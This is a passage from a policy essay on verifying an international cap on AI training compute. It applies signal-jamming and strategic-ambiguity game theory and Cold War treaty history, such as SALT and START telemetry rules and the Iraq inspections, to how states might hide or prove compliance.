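Visible power use should help the monitor. Beaumont notes that the Soviets disguised buildings and roads in Moscow in 1941, but the Germans still recognized the city because its basic layout and river could not be changed. A big data center's power lines and cooling equipment are similarly fixed. But observers must also know what they are looking at. Foreign analysts failed to recognize Iraq's electromagnetic plant before the war, even though it also needed a great deal of electricity.

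Private ownership is a less reliable safeguard. Despite their commercial secrecy, frontier AI companies have more potential witnesses than a closed state institute, because they have investors and suppliers, and their employees change jobs. But German companies helped their government rearm for years, which shows that private firms can take part in a violation as well as provide evidence of it.

Defectors may not expose a hidden program quickly. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, employed many times more people than are listed as contributors in papers on leading AI models, yet about 16 years passed before a senior insider defected. Whistleblower programs might work better, but a state that punishes dissent can frighten the people who know most into staying silent.

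Computing also leaves less evidence behind than nuclear or biological work. Inspectors can find uranium particles years after the work has stopped, and the tissue samples from Sverdlovsk still existed after the Soviet Union collapsed. A finished training run leaves a model file that fits on a few disks, along with records that its owner can delete. Unless monitors have already stored power readings or fingerprints of network traffic somewhere the violator can't reach, they may have little to examine afterwards.

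Finally, B would not have to keep its secret for long, because ten of its data centers working together could exceed the cap in about a month. Even a cover story exposed within a year, which would have been too soon for Biopreparat, could give B enough time to train a prohibited model.

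## Models in which a state deliberately adds noise

State B can spend resources to make state A's evidence less informative, which economists call signal jamming. For instance, it can keep all its data centers so busy that a busy one no longer stands out. It then doesn't have to wait for an innocent explanation to turn up. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, writes that the goal is to "make inferences imprecise".

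Two older models from economics explain why people spend resources on jamming even when the observer knows about it.

### Distortions that everyone expects

The economist Bengt Holmström studied young managers whose employers can't see their talent or effort, only their results, which also depend on luck. The employers subtract the effect of the effort they expect and credit the rest to talent and luck, so a manager who works as hard as expected doesn't seem more talented than she is. She has to keep up that effort because if she worked less, her employers would still subtract the same amount from her lower results and underestimate her talent. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of Holmström's mathematics and found that his conclusions stayed qualitatively the same.

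Fudenberg and Tirole (1986), in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, applied similar reasoning to price wars. A company that has just entered a market doesn't know how profitable it will be there, so it uses its current profits to decide whether to stay. The established company starts a price war to lower those profits and make them harder to interpret. It isn't trying to look tough, since in this model everyone already knows what it is like. The newcomer expects the price war and allows for it, so it isn't deceived. The established company still fights the price war because otherwise the newcomer would earn more than expected and overestimate how well the market suits it. In a related model by Rasmusen (1997), the possibility that a company is manipulating its profits can either discourage or encourage a rival.

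In both examples, the observer can work out how large the distortion is and subtract it. If B added exactly 10 percent to the power use of every data center and A knew this, A would lose no information. Random noise is worse for the observer because there is no fixed amount to subtract.

Slantchev notes that signal jamming typically involves a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. In one of his examples, a state starts a crisis and its opponent must decide whether to resist. States that are willing to fight always escalate, and weak ones sometimes bluff. The opponent gives way only if it thinks the other side is at least 80 percent likely to fight. If half of all challengers are willing to fight, the weak ones escalate a quarter of the time, so that exactly 80 percent of escalations are genuine. The opponent would always resist if they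 bluffed more, and would always give way if they bluffed less, in which case every weak state would want to bluff.

### A suspect that may be able to jam

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, the suspect could not affect the quality of the evidence, but in *Deterrence games and the disruption of information* (Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2024), the suspect can ruin it. The suspect might be a bomb builder, a computer hacker or a company entering a market. One of the paper's examples is DarkSide, a criminal group that extorted $4.4 million from each of two companies in 2021. When the United States threatened to retaliate, DarkSide said it was shutting down, which experts thought might be a ruse to confuse its pursuers.

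The game has two players, an observer and a suspect. The suspect may have a technology that jams the observer's intelligence. The suspect knows whether it has this technology, but the observer knows only the probability β that it does. The suspect then secretly complies or violates and, if it has the technology, decides whether to jam.

The observer's intelligence produces either an alarm or an all-clear. Without jamming, it is right with probability α, which is strictly between 1/2 and 1, so the detection probability is α and the false-alarm probability is 1 − α. With jamming, both probabilities are 1/2. After seeing the signal, the observer decides whether to punish the suspect. Punishment also destroys whatever the suspect has built.

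The table gives the payoffs, with the numbers for a worked example in brackets.

| | Observer holds back | Observer punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect complies** | Suspect w1 (0.6), observer 1 | Suspect r1 (0.2), observer r2 (0.3) |
| **Suspect violates** | Suspect 1, observer 0 | Suspect 0, observer w2 (0.6) |

Each r is smaller than the matching w, and all four lie between 0 and 1. The suspect most wants to violate and escape punishment. The observer most wants compliance without punishment, and would rather punish an innocent suspect than let a violation succeed.

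In this model, only violators jam the observer's intelligence. A compliant suspect wants that intelligence to be accurate because it will probably clear the suspect, whereas a violator prefers it to be no more accurate than chance.

The outcome depends on how accurate the signal is and how strongly the observer suspects that the other side can jam it. Ma and colleagues find that the combinations of these two factors fall into five regions, each with essentially one equilibrium.

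| Region | Accuracy (α) | Suspicion of jamming (β) | Observer | Suspect that can jam | Suspect that can't jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Medium | Medium | Punishes after every alarm and never after an all-clear | Always violates | Always complies |
| 2 | High | Low | Punishes after some alarms | Always violates | Sometimes violates |
| 3 | High | High | Punishes after more alarms than in region 2 | Sometimes violates | Always complies |
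| 4 | Low | Low | Punishes after every alarm and some all-clears | Always violates | Sometimes violates |
| 5 | Low | High | Punishes after every alarm and more all-clears than in region 4 | Sometimes violates | Always complies |

Regions 1, 4 and 5 exist only if the suspect cares more about missing a chance to cheat than about getting caught (1 − w1 > r1). Otherwise the observer never punishes after an all-clear.

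The observer punishes only when it thinks the chance of a violation is at least (1 − r2) / (1 − r2 + w2), which is 54 percent in the example. In region 2 the suspect that can jam always violates, and the one that can't does so with probability

p = [(1 − α)(1 − r2)(1 − β) − w2β/2] / [(1 − β)(αw2 + (1 − α)(1 − r2))].

The observer punishes after an alarm with probability

q = (1 − w1) / [α − (1 − α)(w1 − r1)].

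At this value of q, a suspect without jamming is indifferent between violating and complying, because its payoff from violating, 1 − αq, equals its payoff from complying, w1 − (1 − α)(w1 − r1)q.

In region 3 the suspect that can't jam always complies, and the one that can jam violates with probability

p = (1 − α)(1 − r2) / [β(w2/2 + (1 − α)(1 − r2))].

The undecided suspect is now the one that can jam, which an alarm catches only half the time, so 1/2 replaces the first α in the formula for punishment:

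q = (1 − w1) / [1/2 − (1 − α)(w1 − r1)].

The boundary between regions 2 and 3 lies at

β = 2(1 − α)(1 − r2) / [2(1 − α)(1 − r2) + w2].

### From no suspicion to even odds

If the signal is 90 percent accurate, the payoffs in the table put the boundary at β = 0.19. The model is therefore in region 2 when nobody can jam (β = 0) and in region 3 when the observer thinks jamming is as likely as not (β = 0.5).

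| | β = 0 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 11% | 19% |
| Chance that the observer punishes after an alarm | 47% | 87% |
| Chance that a compliant suspect gets punished | 4.7% | 8.7% |
| Observer's payoff | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Suspect's payoff | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Bayes' rule explains the rise in violations. Without jamming, an alarm is nine times as likely after a violation as after compliance (90 percent against 10). When every violator jams, an alarm is only five times as likely (50 percent against 10). If 11 percent of suspects still violated, the probability of guilt after an alarm would be only 39 percent, and the observer would ignore the alarm. Violations therefore become more common until that probability returns to 54 percent.

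In the example, the total rate of violation goes up because more of the suspects can jam, even though the paper also finds that neither type of suspect violates more often as β rises. Suspects that can't jam go from violating 11 percent of the time to never violating, and suspects that can jam go from always violating, when β is just above zero, to violating 38 percent of the time.

If the signal's accuracy improves from 90 to 95 percent while β stays at 0.5, the chance of a violation falls from 19 to 10 percent, and the payoffs rise to 0.90 for the observer and 0.58 for the suspect. In the Baliga model, by contrast, a sensor that sometimes gave proof led to more cheating. Here the improvement also makes false alarms rarer. But even in this model, better intelligence leads to more violations in regions 4 and 5. There the observer already punishes after every alarm, and better intelligence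 makes it more willing to trust an all-clear, so a violator that gets one is safer than before.

### Why the suspect won't give up its jammer

A state gains most from being able to jam when nobody suspects that it can. In the example, when β is below 0.19, a suspect that can jam gets 0.77 and one that can't gets 0.58. Above 0.19, the observer punishes after 87 percent of alarms, and both get 0.57. A violator that jams then has a 43 percent chance of being punished, compared with 42 percent if there were no jamming or suspicion. The observer's harsher response cancels the advantage of jamming and also hurts compliant suspects. In a 2020 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues conclude more starkly that jamming helps the suspect only if the observer thinks it unlikely.

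Both sides would therefore gain if a suspect that can jam could convincingly switch its jammer off. But a promise not to jam isn't credible. If the observer believed it, the observer would go back to punishing after 47 percent of alarms, and a suspect that had secretly kept its jammer could violate and get a payoff of 0.77.

These payoffs also suggest that a state would not give up much to remove the suspicion. It loses about 0.02 when the observer suspects it of jamming, and gains about 0.19 from a jammer the observer doesn't suspect. The sizes depend on the invented payoffs, but the observer has more reason than the suspect to want jamming ruled out. In treaty talks, the observer might have to offer the suspect something in return for ruling it out.

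An earlier model, in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017), gives the suspect another way to prove its innocence. A country that has not built a bomb can open its facilities to show this. Some governments lose little by doing so. Others would rather risk an attack, because opening up would humiliate them at home or show their enemies that they are weak. The observer can't tell which kind of government it faces, so a refusal doesn't prove guilt.

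In the model's numerical example, the observer's intelligence is 80 percent accurate, and the suspected government badly wants a bomb. Governments with low costs open their facilities. Of those that refuse, 82 percent have built a bomb, so even after an intelligence report of no bomb, there is a 53 percent chance that one exists. As a result, the observer still attacks 37.5 percent of the time when a government has refused but has no bomb and the intelligence is correct.

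Jelnov and colleagues compare this with Iraq in 2003. They argue that Saddam Hussein didn't cooperate fully with inspectors because admitting that he had no such weapons would have weakened him at home and against Iran and Israel. The comparison is suggestive but can't show that the invasion happened for the reason in the model. In the model, an innocent country has less to fear from staying closed as the observer's intelligence improves, so even a small downside to inspections can make it refuse them. An innocent suspect may instead benefit from leaking accurate information to the observer, which has less of a downside than opening everything.

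### Several rounds and secret suspicions

The 2024 model has only one round, and Ma and colleagues suggest that others could adapt it to repeated games. Over many rounds, an observer could often identify a jammer from the number of alarms, without learning what it was hiding. Suppose A gets ten independent signals in a year, each 90 percent accurate. A compliant state would set off four or more alarms in about 1 percent of years, and a state that jammed every signal would do so in about 83 percent.

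Patience helps less if the violation is quick. A might get only one or two signals during a month-long run at ten of B's data centers. The one-round model fits such a run fairly well, and much better than it fits a program that needs years of prohibited work.

Another assumption is that the suspect knows how strongly the observer suspects it. Ma and colleagues also consider an observer whose suspicion is secret. In their example, intelligence is only 55 percent accurate, and there is a 10 percent chance that the observer thinks jamming very likely (β = 0.9) rather than unlikely (β = 0.1). The more suspicious observer does better, with a payoff of 0.735 against 0.611, because it always punishes and the suspect, expecting a more trusting observer, hasn't held back. So the finding that suspicion hurts the observer depends on the suspect knowing about that suspicion. A government that privately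 doubts its sensors might prefer to keep quiet, although this would not deter the other side.

### When compliant states jam too

The assumption that only violators jam is the hardest to accept for computing. It follows from payoffs in which a compliant state has no secrets to protect. But a compliant B might want to hide permitted military work or a commercial customer's plans, and the measures it used to hide them could also ruin A's evidence about training.

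Ma and colleagues don't work out this case, but their payoffs can be applied to it. In this example, the signal is still 90 percent accurate, but half of all suspects now have secrets that force them to jam whether or not they comply. If the observer can't see the jamming, such a suspect sets off an alarm half the time whatever it does. Complying is then worth 0.4 to it and violating 0.5, so it violates. A suspect that valued compliance more might still comply, but it would have less reason to, because compliance no longer protects it from false alarms.

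Now suppose the observer can see who is jamming. It learns nothing else about those suspects, so it has to guess, and in equilibrium it punishes two thirds of them. Suspects who jam violate 54 percent of the time. The other suspects behave as if jamming didn't exist.

Suspects stop jamming if the observer can see it and nobody is forced to jam. The observer can then take jamming as a sign of guilt, so no suspect gains from it.

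| Who jams | Chance of a violation | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can | 11% | 0.89 |
| Half can; only violators do, and the observer can't see it | 19% | 0.81 |
| Half must, and the observer can't see it | 50% | 0.62 |
| Half must, and the observer can see it | 33% | 0.67 |
| Half can but needn't, and the observer can see it | 11% | 0.89 |

Making jamming visible helps in both cases, but it solves the problem only if compliant states don't need to jam. An agreement would therefore need to give them another way to protect their secrets before treating jamming as suspicious.

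### Encrypted missile telemetry

During the Cold War, the superpowers had to decide how to treat jamming that was visible and sometimes had a legitimate purpose. A missile on a test flight broadcasts telemetry, measurements such as its acceleration and when its stages separate, which engineers use to judge the test. The other side could intercept these broadcasts and use them to help check limits on how many warheads a missile carried. Encrypting the telemetry protected military secrets, but it also hid evidence about compliance.

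The superpowers had banned some kinds of concealment before they dealt with telemetry. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, the SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 prohibited interference with the other side's national technical means and "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". It didn't require either side to change its current construction practices.

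SALT II repeated these rules in 1979 and applied them to missile tests. The treaty text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side to encrypt telemetry except where this "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". The same article banned shelters over missile silos if they impeded verification, but allowed tests of devices meant to fool missile defenses.

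The telemetry rule was a compromise likely to cause disputes, because it banned encryption only when it impeded verification. Only the side that encrypted a broadcast knew exactly what was in it. To show that encryption had impeded verification, the other side would have had to explain which measurements it was missing, which would have revealed something about what it could intercept and how it used that data.

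In January 1984, President Reagan informed Congress that the Soviet Union was violating the telemetry provision (Reagan Library, 1984). A later report in the American Presidency Project's collection reaffirmed this. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the administration had issued three reports on Soviet noncompliance by the end of 1985. A member of Congress entered a more detailed accusation in the Congressional Record that the Soviets encrypted 95 to 100 percent of the telemetry from some missiles. All these accusations came from the American side, and the last is weaker evidence than a neutral estimate because it appeared in a long list of charges against the Soviet Union.

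The dispute doesn't match the most optimistic case in the table above, in which visible jamming disappears. American listeners could tell when a broadcast was encrypted, but this was weak evidence of cheating because the treaty allowed some encryption and a state could want it for other reasons. Punishment would also have hurt the United States more than the model assumes, since a harsh response would have put the remaining limits at risk.

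The 1991 START treaty replaced the general standard with detailed rules. The US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* allowed encryption only in tests of former and retired missile types and in at most two tests a year of one existing type. Even in those tests, a state could encrypt only data about the missile's front section, and only after that section had separated. It could not encrypt data about the stages or the warhead-release mechanism.

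START also required each side to help the other understand the data. Within 65 days of a test, the testing state had to hand over tapes of the broadcast, a guide to reading them and a record of the missile's acceleration. It had to demonstrate the playback equipment and, on request, let the other side acquire it, with training and spare parts. If the tapes were incomplete or of poor quality, the recipient could complain, and the testing state had 45 days to explain the fault or, if possible, send better copies.

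The protocol also allowed for a technical problem during re-entry, when hot, electrically charged gas surrounds the warhead. A state could record measurements from that phase on board instead of broadcasting them, but it had to share the recording if it recovered it. Where possible, it also had to broadcast measurements from before and after that phase.

New START, the successor treaty of 2010, applied its ban only to particular launches. According to the text from the US Department of Defense, a state that intended to consider a launch for telemetry exchange could not encrypt the data it might hand over or block access to the broadcast.

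### What a similar rule for AI would prohibit

The telemetry rules don't mention computing, so applying them to AI is an inference. A rule modeled on SALT II would forbid a state from deliberately degrading the evidence the agreement relies on when doing so impeded verification. It would cover tampering with agreed sensors, running pointless computations to disguise a data center's normal activity, and encrypting traffic that monitors had a right to read. Ordinary encryption of customers' data would remain legal, as would construction practices that were common before the agreement.

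Under such a rule, if A found that B had disabled a power meter on purpose, it could accuse B of that without establishing what the chips had been doing. But intent would be hard to prove, because meters fail and companies have good commercial reasons to fill quiet hours with low-priority work. SALT II let the two sides take cases of unintended interference to a joint commission, and an AI agreement would need something similar for broken sensors and missing records.

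Negotiators could draw on START for a stricter rule that depends less on intent. They would list the measurements that a state must never hide, perhaps each site's power use, its number of chips and the chip-hours in its work records. They would also set deadlines for handing over the data and repairing faults. Low-priority work would be legal, but it would have to appear in the records like any other job, so that monitors could select it for a rerun. A state that claimed to be filling spare capacity would have to show which jobs it had run.

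START's exemptions are harder to copy. A state could encrypt the data from a few missile tests each year, except for data about the stages or the release of warheads. Exempting two data centers would be a much larger concession, because each of B's data centers could complete a prohibited run in about 290 days. A secret military site with 1,000 of the same chips would need almost eight years. Exempting a site that small might be tolerable if monitors could count the chips and verify that B didn't connect them to other chips.

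## Keeping others unsure without necessarily cheating

A state can protect a military data center by declining to say what the site is for, without disabling a meter or encrypting anything. Strategic opacity is a state's standing policy of leaving others unsure of its capabilities, whether or not it is cheating.

Opacity differs from both deception and signal jamming. State B deceives state A if it says it uses a site for weather forecasting while it trains a prohibited model there. It jams A's evidence if it runs pointless computing jobs to make A's power readings harder to interpret. B is being opaque if it replies every year, about every site, that it never discusses military computing.

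### Deterrence by doubt

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) argue in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* that secrecy can sometimes reduce the spread of weapons, because doubt about whether a state is armed can partly substitute for having weapons. Governments, by contrast, usually treat such secrecy as dangerous and inspections as a way to build trust.

In their model, a big power decides whether to attack a small power that may have secretly acquired advanced weapons. The small power first chooses whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. The inspectors never make mistakes and cost very little, so a small power that refuses them must have a reason other than saving money.

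The small power doesn't know whether the big power's leader is a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who attacks whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist, who attacks only if the small power is unarmed. The big power is uncertain too, because a few small powers are reckless and might pass their weapons to terrorists, and inspectors can find weapons but can't determine intentions.

If opportunists can see whether a state is armed, they attack any state that isn't. A small power therefore tries to arm if the weapons are worth their price. If it refuses inspections whether or not it is armed, opportunists have to guess, and those who would gain little from an attack hold back. This makes being unarmed safer, so the small power has less reason to pay for weapons. It can't give them up entirely, because opportunists would then have no reason to doubt that it was unarmed.

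Armed and unarmed states both keep quiet about whether they have weapons. An armed state could scare off opportunists by showing its weapons, but this may convince the big power that it is reckless, and the big power would rather attack a reckless armed state than live with it. An unarmed state keeps quiet to hide its weakness from opportunists. If armed states showed their weapons, this wouldn't work, because any state that refused would be exposed as unarmed.

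An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this can make. Half of the big power's possible leaders are doves. The others gain between 0 and 4 from attacking an unarmed state, with gains spread evenly across that range, and lose 6 from attacking an armed one. If the big power leaves an armed state alone, it loses 2 when that state is ordinary and 10 when it is reckless. One in ten states is reckless, and weapons programs succeed half the time. With these numbers, the non-dove leaders who gain less than 3.2 are opportunists (40 percent of all leaders), and the rest are hawks (10 percent).

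Let κ be the cost of a program divided by the protection it can be expected to give in a war. A secretive, ordinary small power is undecided about arming when the chance of an attack equals κ. If it tries to arm with probability x, the leader who is undecided about attacking is the one whose gain equals

0.5 × [0.1 × (6 − 10) + 0.9 × x × (6 − 2)] = 1.8x − 0.2.

When κ is 0.45, leaders who gain more than 0.4 attack, so x is one third.

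| Relative cost of arming (κ) | Chance the small power is armed, if inspected | Same, if secretive | Chance of attack, if inspected | Same, if secretive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 50% | 20% | 30% | 45% |
| 0.35 | 50% | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% | 30% | 30% |

At a cost of 0.45, every kind of big-power leader does better if the small power is secretive, because a secretive small power is much less likely to be armed. But attacks also become more common. Some opportunists attack armed states they would have left alone had they known those states were armed, so the small power can lose from its own secrecy.

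Secrecy stops helping the big power when weapons are too cheap or too expensive. If they are cheap, the small power arms anyway and secrecy only hides the result. If they are expensive enough (above 0.5 in the example), an ordinary small power wouldn't arm even under inspection, and the usual argument for inspections holds.

Demanding inspections can also backfire. In one version of the model, the big power first sends either a conciliatory message or a tough one that amounts to a demand for inspections. Opportunists send the tough message because they want to know whether they can attack, and the small power responds by arming. Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message, since knowing whether the small power is armed would not change what they do. If hawks are too common, the conciliatory message does not reassure the small power.

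All this depends on the big power being unable to credibly promise that it will leave an unarmed state alone. With a credible promise, it could inspect without giving the small power a reason to arm.

### Israel

For decades, Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons, though foreign governments generally believe it has them. It never signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, so it can stay silent without breaking a promise to accept that treaty's inspections. Baliga and Sjöström cite a press account that the policy may deter enemies while avoiding the sanctions or regional arms race that an open declaration might cause.

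The policy has lasted, but it is a poor test of the model because Israel's rivals had little doubt that it had nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein knew about Israel's arsenal, and former aides said he wanted Iraqi weapons partly to balance it. Their accounts appear in *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the 2004 report by Charles Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the US-led invasion of 2003. Israel's silence may be useful mainly for diplomacy, because it spares other governments from having to react to an announcement.

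### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, and by the mid-1990s it had no stocks of military importance. But it destroyed them without keeping the records that could have proved it, as War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* recounts. One of Saddam's advisers later said that decision damaged Iraq as much as the invasion of Kuwait did.

According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam had two conflicting aims. He wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, which required convincing proof that Iraq had disarmed. He also wanted Iran to fear that Iraq still had chemical weapons, which he believed had saved his regime in the Iran-Iraq War (1980–1988). He thought the inspectors' failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran hesitate.

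Admitting more didn't help Iraq either. In 1995 Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a mass of hidden documents and admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. Inspectors concluded that Iraq had been deceiving them and probably had more to hide. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that further revelations and continued denial both made the lifting of sanctions unlikely.

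Much of what Iraq hid had nothing to do with banned weapons. Security officers removed papers about Saddam's family, prisoners and human rights abuses before inspectors arrived. The military industry ministry concealed illegal purchases of conventional arms. In 1998 Saddam kept inspectors out of a Baath Party headquarters because, a former official said, he feared they would pass his location to American bombers. *Regime Strategic Intent* acknowledges that Western intelligence struggled to tell these precautions from efforts to hide weapons.

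Even Iraqi generals were unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Many learned only in December 2002, from Saddam himself, that they would have to fight without them. The Americans seemed so certain that his minister of military industry began to wonder whether Iraq was hiding something after all. By then Iraq had readmitted inspectors, who carried out 731 inspections in under four months and watched Iraq begin destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The United States and its allies judged that Iraq had cooperated too little and too late, and invaded in March 2003.

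The evidence that Saddam was bluffing is weaker than this account suggests. Investigators found no written strategy, and their main sources were prisoners who feared prosecution. One former minister said Saddam never spoke openly of bluffing. No Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an imminent threat in those years, so a bluff aimed at Iran would have been less urgent. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2004) dismissed Duelfer's claims about Saddam's intentions as hearsay and conjecture. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam also felt the United States must already know the true state of his programs. If so, he may not have realized how much doubt remained in Washington.

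RFE/RL reported that Duelfer's inspectors found that Iraq had a deliberate policy of ambiguity, aimed mainly at Iran. But a country can't be ambiguous toward only one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* studies this problem in a model with one adversary inclined to attack a weak country and another inclined to strike first at a country that is becoming strong. It finds that staying ambiguous can be the best response, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Doubt about Iraq's weapons may have restrained Iran, but it also helped the American case for war.

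### What states choose to reveal

States also keep real capabilities secret because disclosure would ruin them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call these clandestine capabilities. Unlike a tank, a cyberattack may stop working once the enemy learns about it and repairs the flaw it uses. But a state can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps hidden.

Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that, in a long peacetime rivalry, whether a state conceals or reveals a capability depends largely on whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond. A state will conceal a unique capability that is easy to counter, but can risk revealing one that has substitutes and would be slow to counter.

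The main case in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021) is the American effort to track Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States kept its success secret, because tracking gave it a unique warning of war and it expected the Soviets to counter it if they found out. A spy ring in the US Navy then revealed it. The Soviets built longer-range missiles, which let their submarines stay in safer waters near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered some of the capability and talked about it in public, confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. Long says the Americans wanted to persuade Moscow that it couldn't win the competition.

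Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can reveal and conceal at the same time. A navy can show that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding how its missile works. Green and Long's earlier essay describes a similar case from the 1980s, when the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective but apparently fed them false information about the technology. Holmes adds that extreme secrecy also makes a military less effective, since crews who can't practice with a weapon will use it badly.

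An AI developer's secrets vary in the same way. A developer has good reason to hide a better training algorithm, because a rival that learns of it can copy it within months. Learning how many chips are in a known data center helps a rival much less, since it still has to buy its own.

### Secrecy around frontier AI

If compliant states are secretive too, secrecy is weak evidence of cheating. Suppose state A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that state B is cheating, and B refuses to answer a question about one of its sites. If 90 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant states would refuse, A's estimate should rise to 50 percent. If 60 percent of compliant states would refuse, it should rise only to 14 percent. A violator can therefore benefit from other states' secrecy even if it did nothing to encourage it.

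Withholding information is already customary in frontier AI. OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, partly for competitive reasons. Epoch AI has to estimate how many chips the largest buyers own. As of mid-November 2026, the United States and China had not published the details of their AI incident channel.

Different motives for secrecy call for different remedies. A company with a commercial motive wants to hide its methods and customers from competitors, and might accept a monitor bound to confidentiality. An owner with a security motive fears theft and sabotage, so it will care most about how well the monitor protects what it learns. A government with a strategic motive wants to keep its rival unsure, so no promise of confidentiality will satisfy it if that rival is the monitor.

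There is much less public evidence of strategic opacity about AI than of commercial opacity. The silence about the incident channel could be strategic, but it could equally mean that officials hadn't settled the details. A government could also present strategic secrecy as commercial, since its companies do have trade secrets.

### How much opacity an agreement could tolerate

The strongest reason to tolerate some secrecy is to protect model weights, the parameters that training produces. Anyone who steals them gets the finished model without doing the training, so theft would defeat a cap on training as surely as a secret run would. Monitors can add up chips and chip-hours without seeing the weights. Rerunning a sample of the work is harder because the checking computer needs a copy of the model, and that computer would have to be isolated from both states' networks.

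Another argument is that full openness could cause panic. If A learned that B was weeks away from a much stronger model, it might sabotage B's data centers, and if it learned that B was far behind, it might press its advantage. Baliga and Sjöström's model gives this some support, since in it a state that can't hide its weakness has more reason to arm. But Iraq's experience suggests that doubt can invite an attack, because a worried government may assume the worst.

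The model also gives a reason to think opacity would do little to discourage cheating on a training cap. In the model, opacity reduces arming only when arming is fairly expensive relative to its value. B could exceed the cap with one of its 200 data centers, so the computing would be cheap. The main deterrent to cheating would be the risk of punishment, and opacity lowers that risk. The small power in the model also never promised to stay unarmed, whereas B would have signed an agreement that depends on others being able to check compliance.

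Negotiators could therefore let a state stay silent about its weights, algorithms and customers, but require it to answer questions about the measurements on a START-style list, such as its number of chips. Refusing to answer those questions would then be a breach in itself. It would also be better evidence of cheating, because most compliant states, having agreed to answer, would have little reason to refuse.

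## How a compliant state can prove it is not cheating, and what that costs

State B can say it is keeping the agreement, but it would say the same if it were cheating. In terms of Bayes' rule, the statement has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should barely change what state A believes. B needs to do something that a violator would find too burdensome to copy. Economists call this a costly signal. The name is slightly misleading, because the signal may burden an honest state very little as long as it would burden a violator heavily.

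Suppose B would gain 10 from A's trust, for example because A would sell it more chips. If B were compliant, letting inspectors into any data center at a day's notice would lose it 4 in exposed secrets. A violator would lose the same 4 and would also have a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing another 30, for an expected loss of 19. A compliant state would accept the inspections and a violator would refuse, so A could trust a state that accepted them. But if the secrets were worth 12, even a compliant state would refuse, and A would learn little from its refusal.

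### Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state can always prove it isn't arming by giving its rival enough access, and uses a model to explain why states so often don't.

In each period, A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or its own arms buildup. B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail. Under a deal, B doesn't arm and A makes more generous offers, which stop if A catches B cheating. The deal has to meet two requirements.

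The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to deter B:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here k is the cost of arming for one period, λ is the chance that arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. Both sides give the next period a weight of δ relative to this one. B can expect W from a conflict once it is armed, and gets V if the deal collapses. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict. The left side is the reward B could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is B's gain from cheating.

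The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that A would rather exploit it than keep the deal:

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what A could expect from a conflict after learning what the monitors saw. The right side is the total value of the disputed issues over all periods. The left side is the sum of the current period's value, what A could get by turning on B, and what B could get by expelling the monitors and arming. If the left side exceeds the right, no division of the issues will keep both A and B in the deal.

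Suppose, with invented numbers, that δ = 0.9, so that the total is 10, and that λ = 0.1, k = 0.075, W = 6 and V = 3. Without a deal, B would arm and A would tolerate it, so S is only the saved cost of arming, about 0.39. A then needs at least a 50 percent chance of detecting an attempt. If being armed were worth 7 to B instead of 6, A would need at least a 78 percent chance.

Suppose A can manage only 20 percent on its own, and inspections would raise that to 60 percent. If the inspections also raise A's prospects in a conflict from 4 to 6, the left side of the security condition is 9.3 and the deal holds. If they raise A's prospects to 7, the left side is 10.2 and there is no deal, even though both states would be better off with one.

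In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But the model leaves out false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect a modest number to make little difference and a larger number to make deals harder to sustain, which matters for a technology as ambiguous as computing.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the INF Treaty

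Coe and Vaynman looked for this trade-off in the historical record. They argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors to protect his life, and they cite research by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for the usual explanation, that he was bluffing Iran. The agency that had hidden Iraq's weapons programs also guarded Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programs without learning about his security. His fear was reasonable, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

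Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its land and air forces because inspectors would have seen how weak those forces were. The Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. Ministers feared revealing this weakness to friends as well as enemies, because France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

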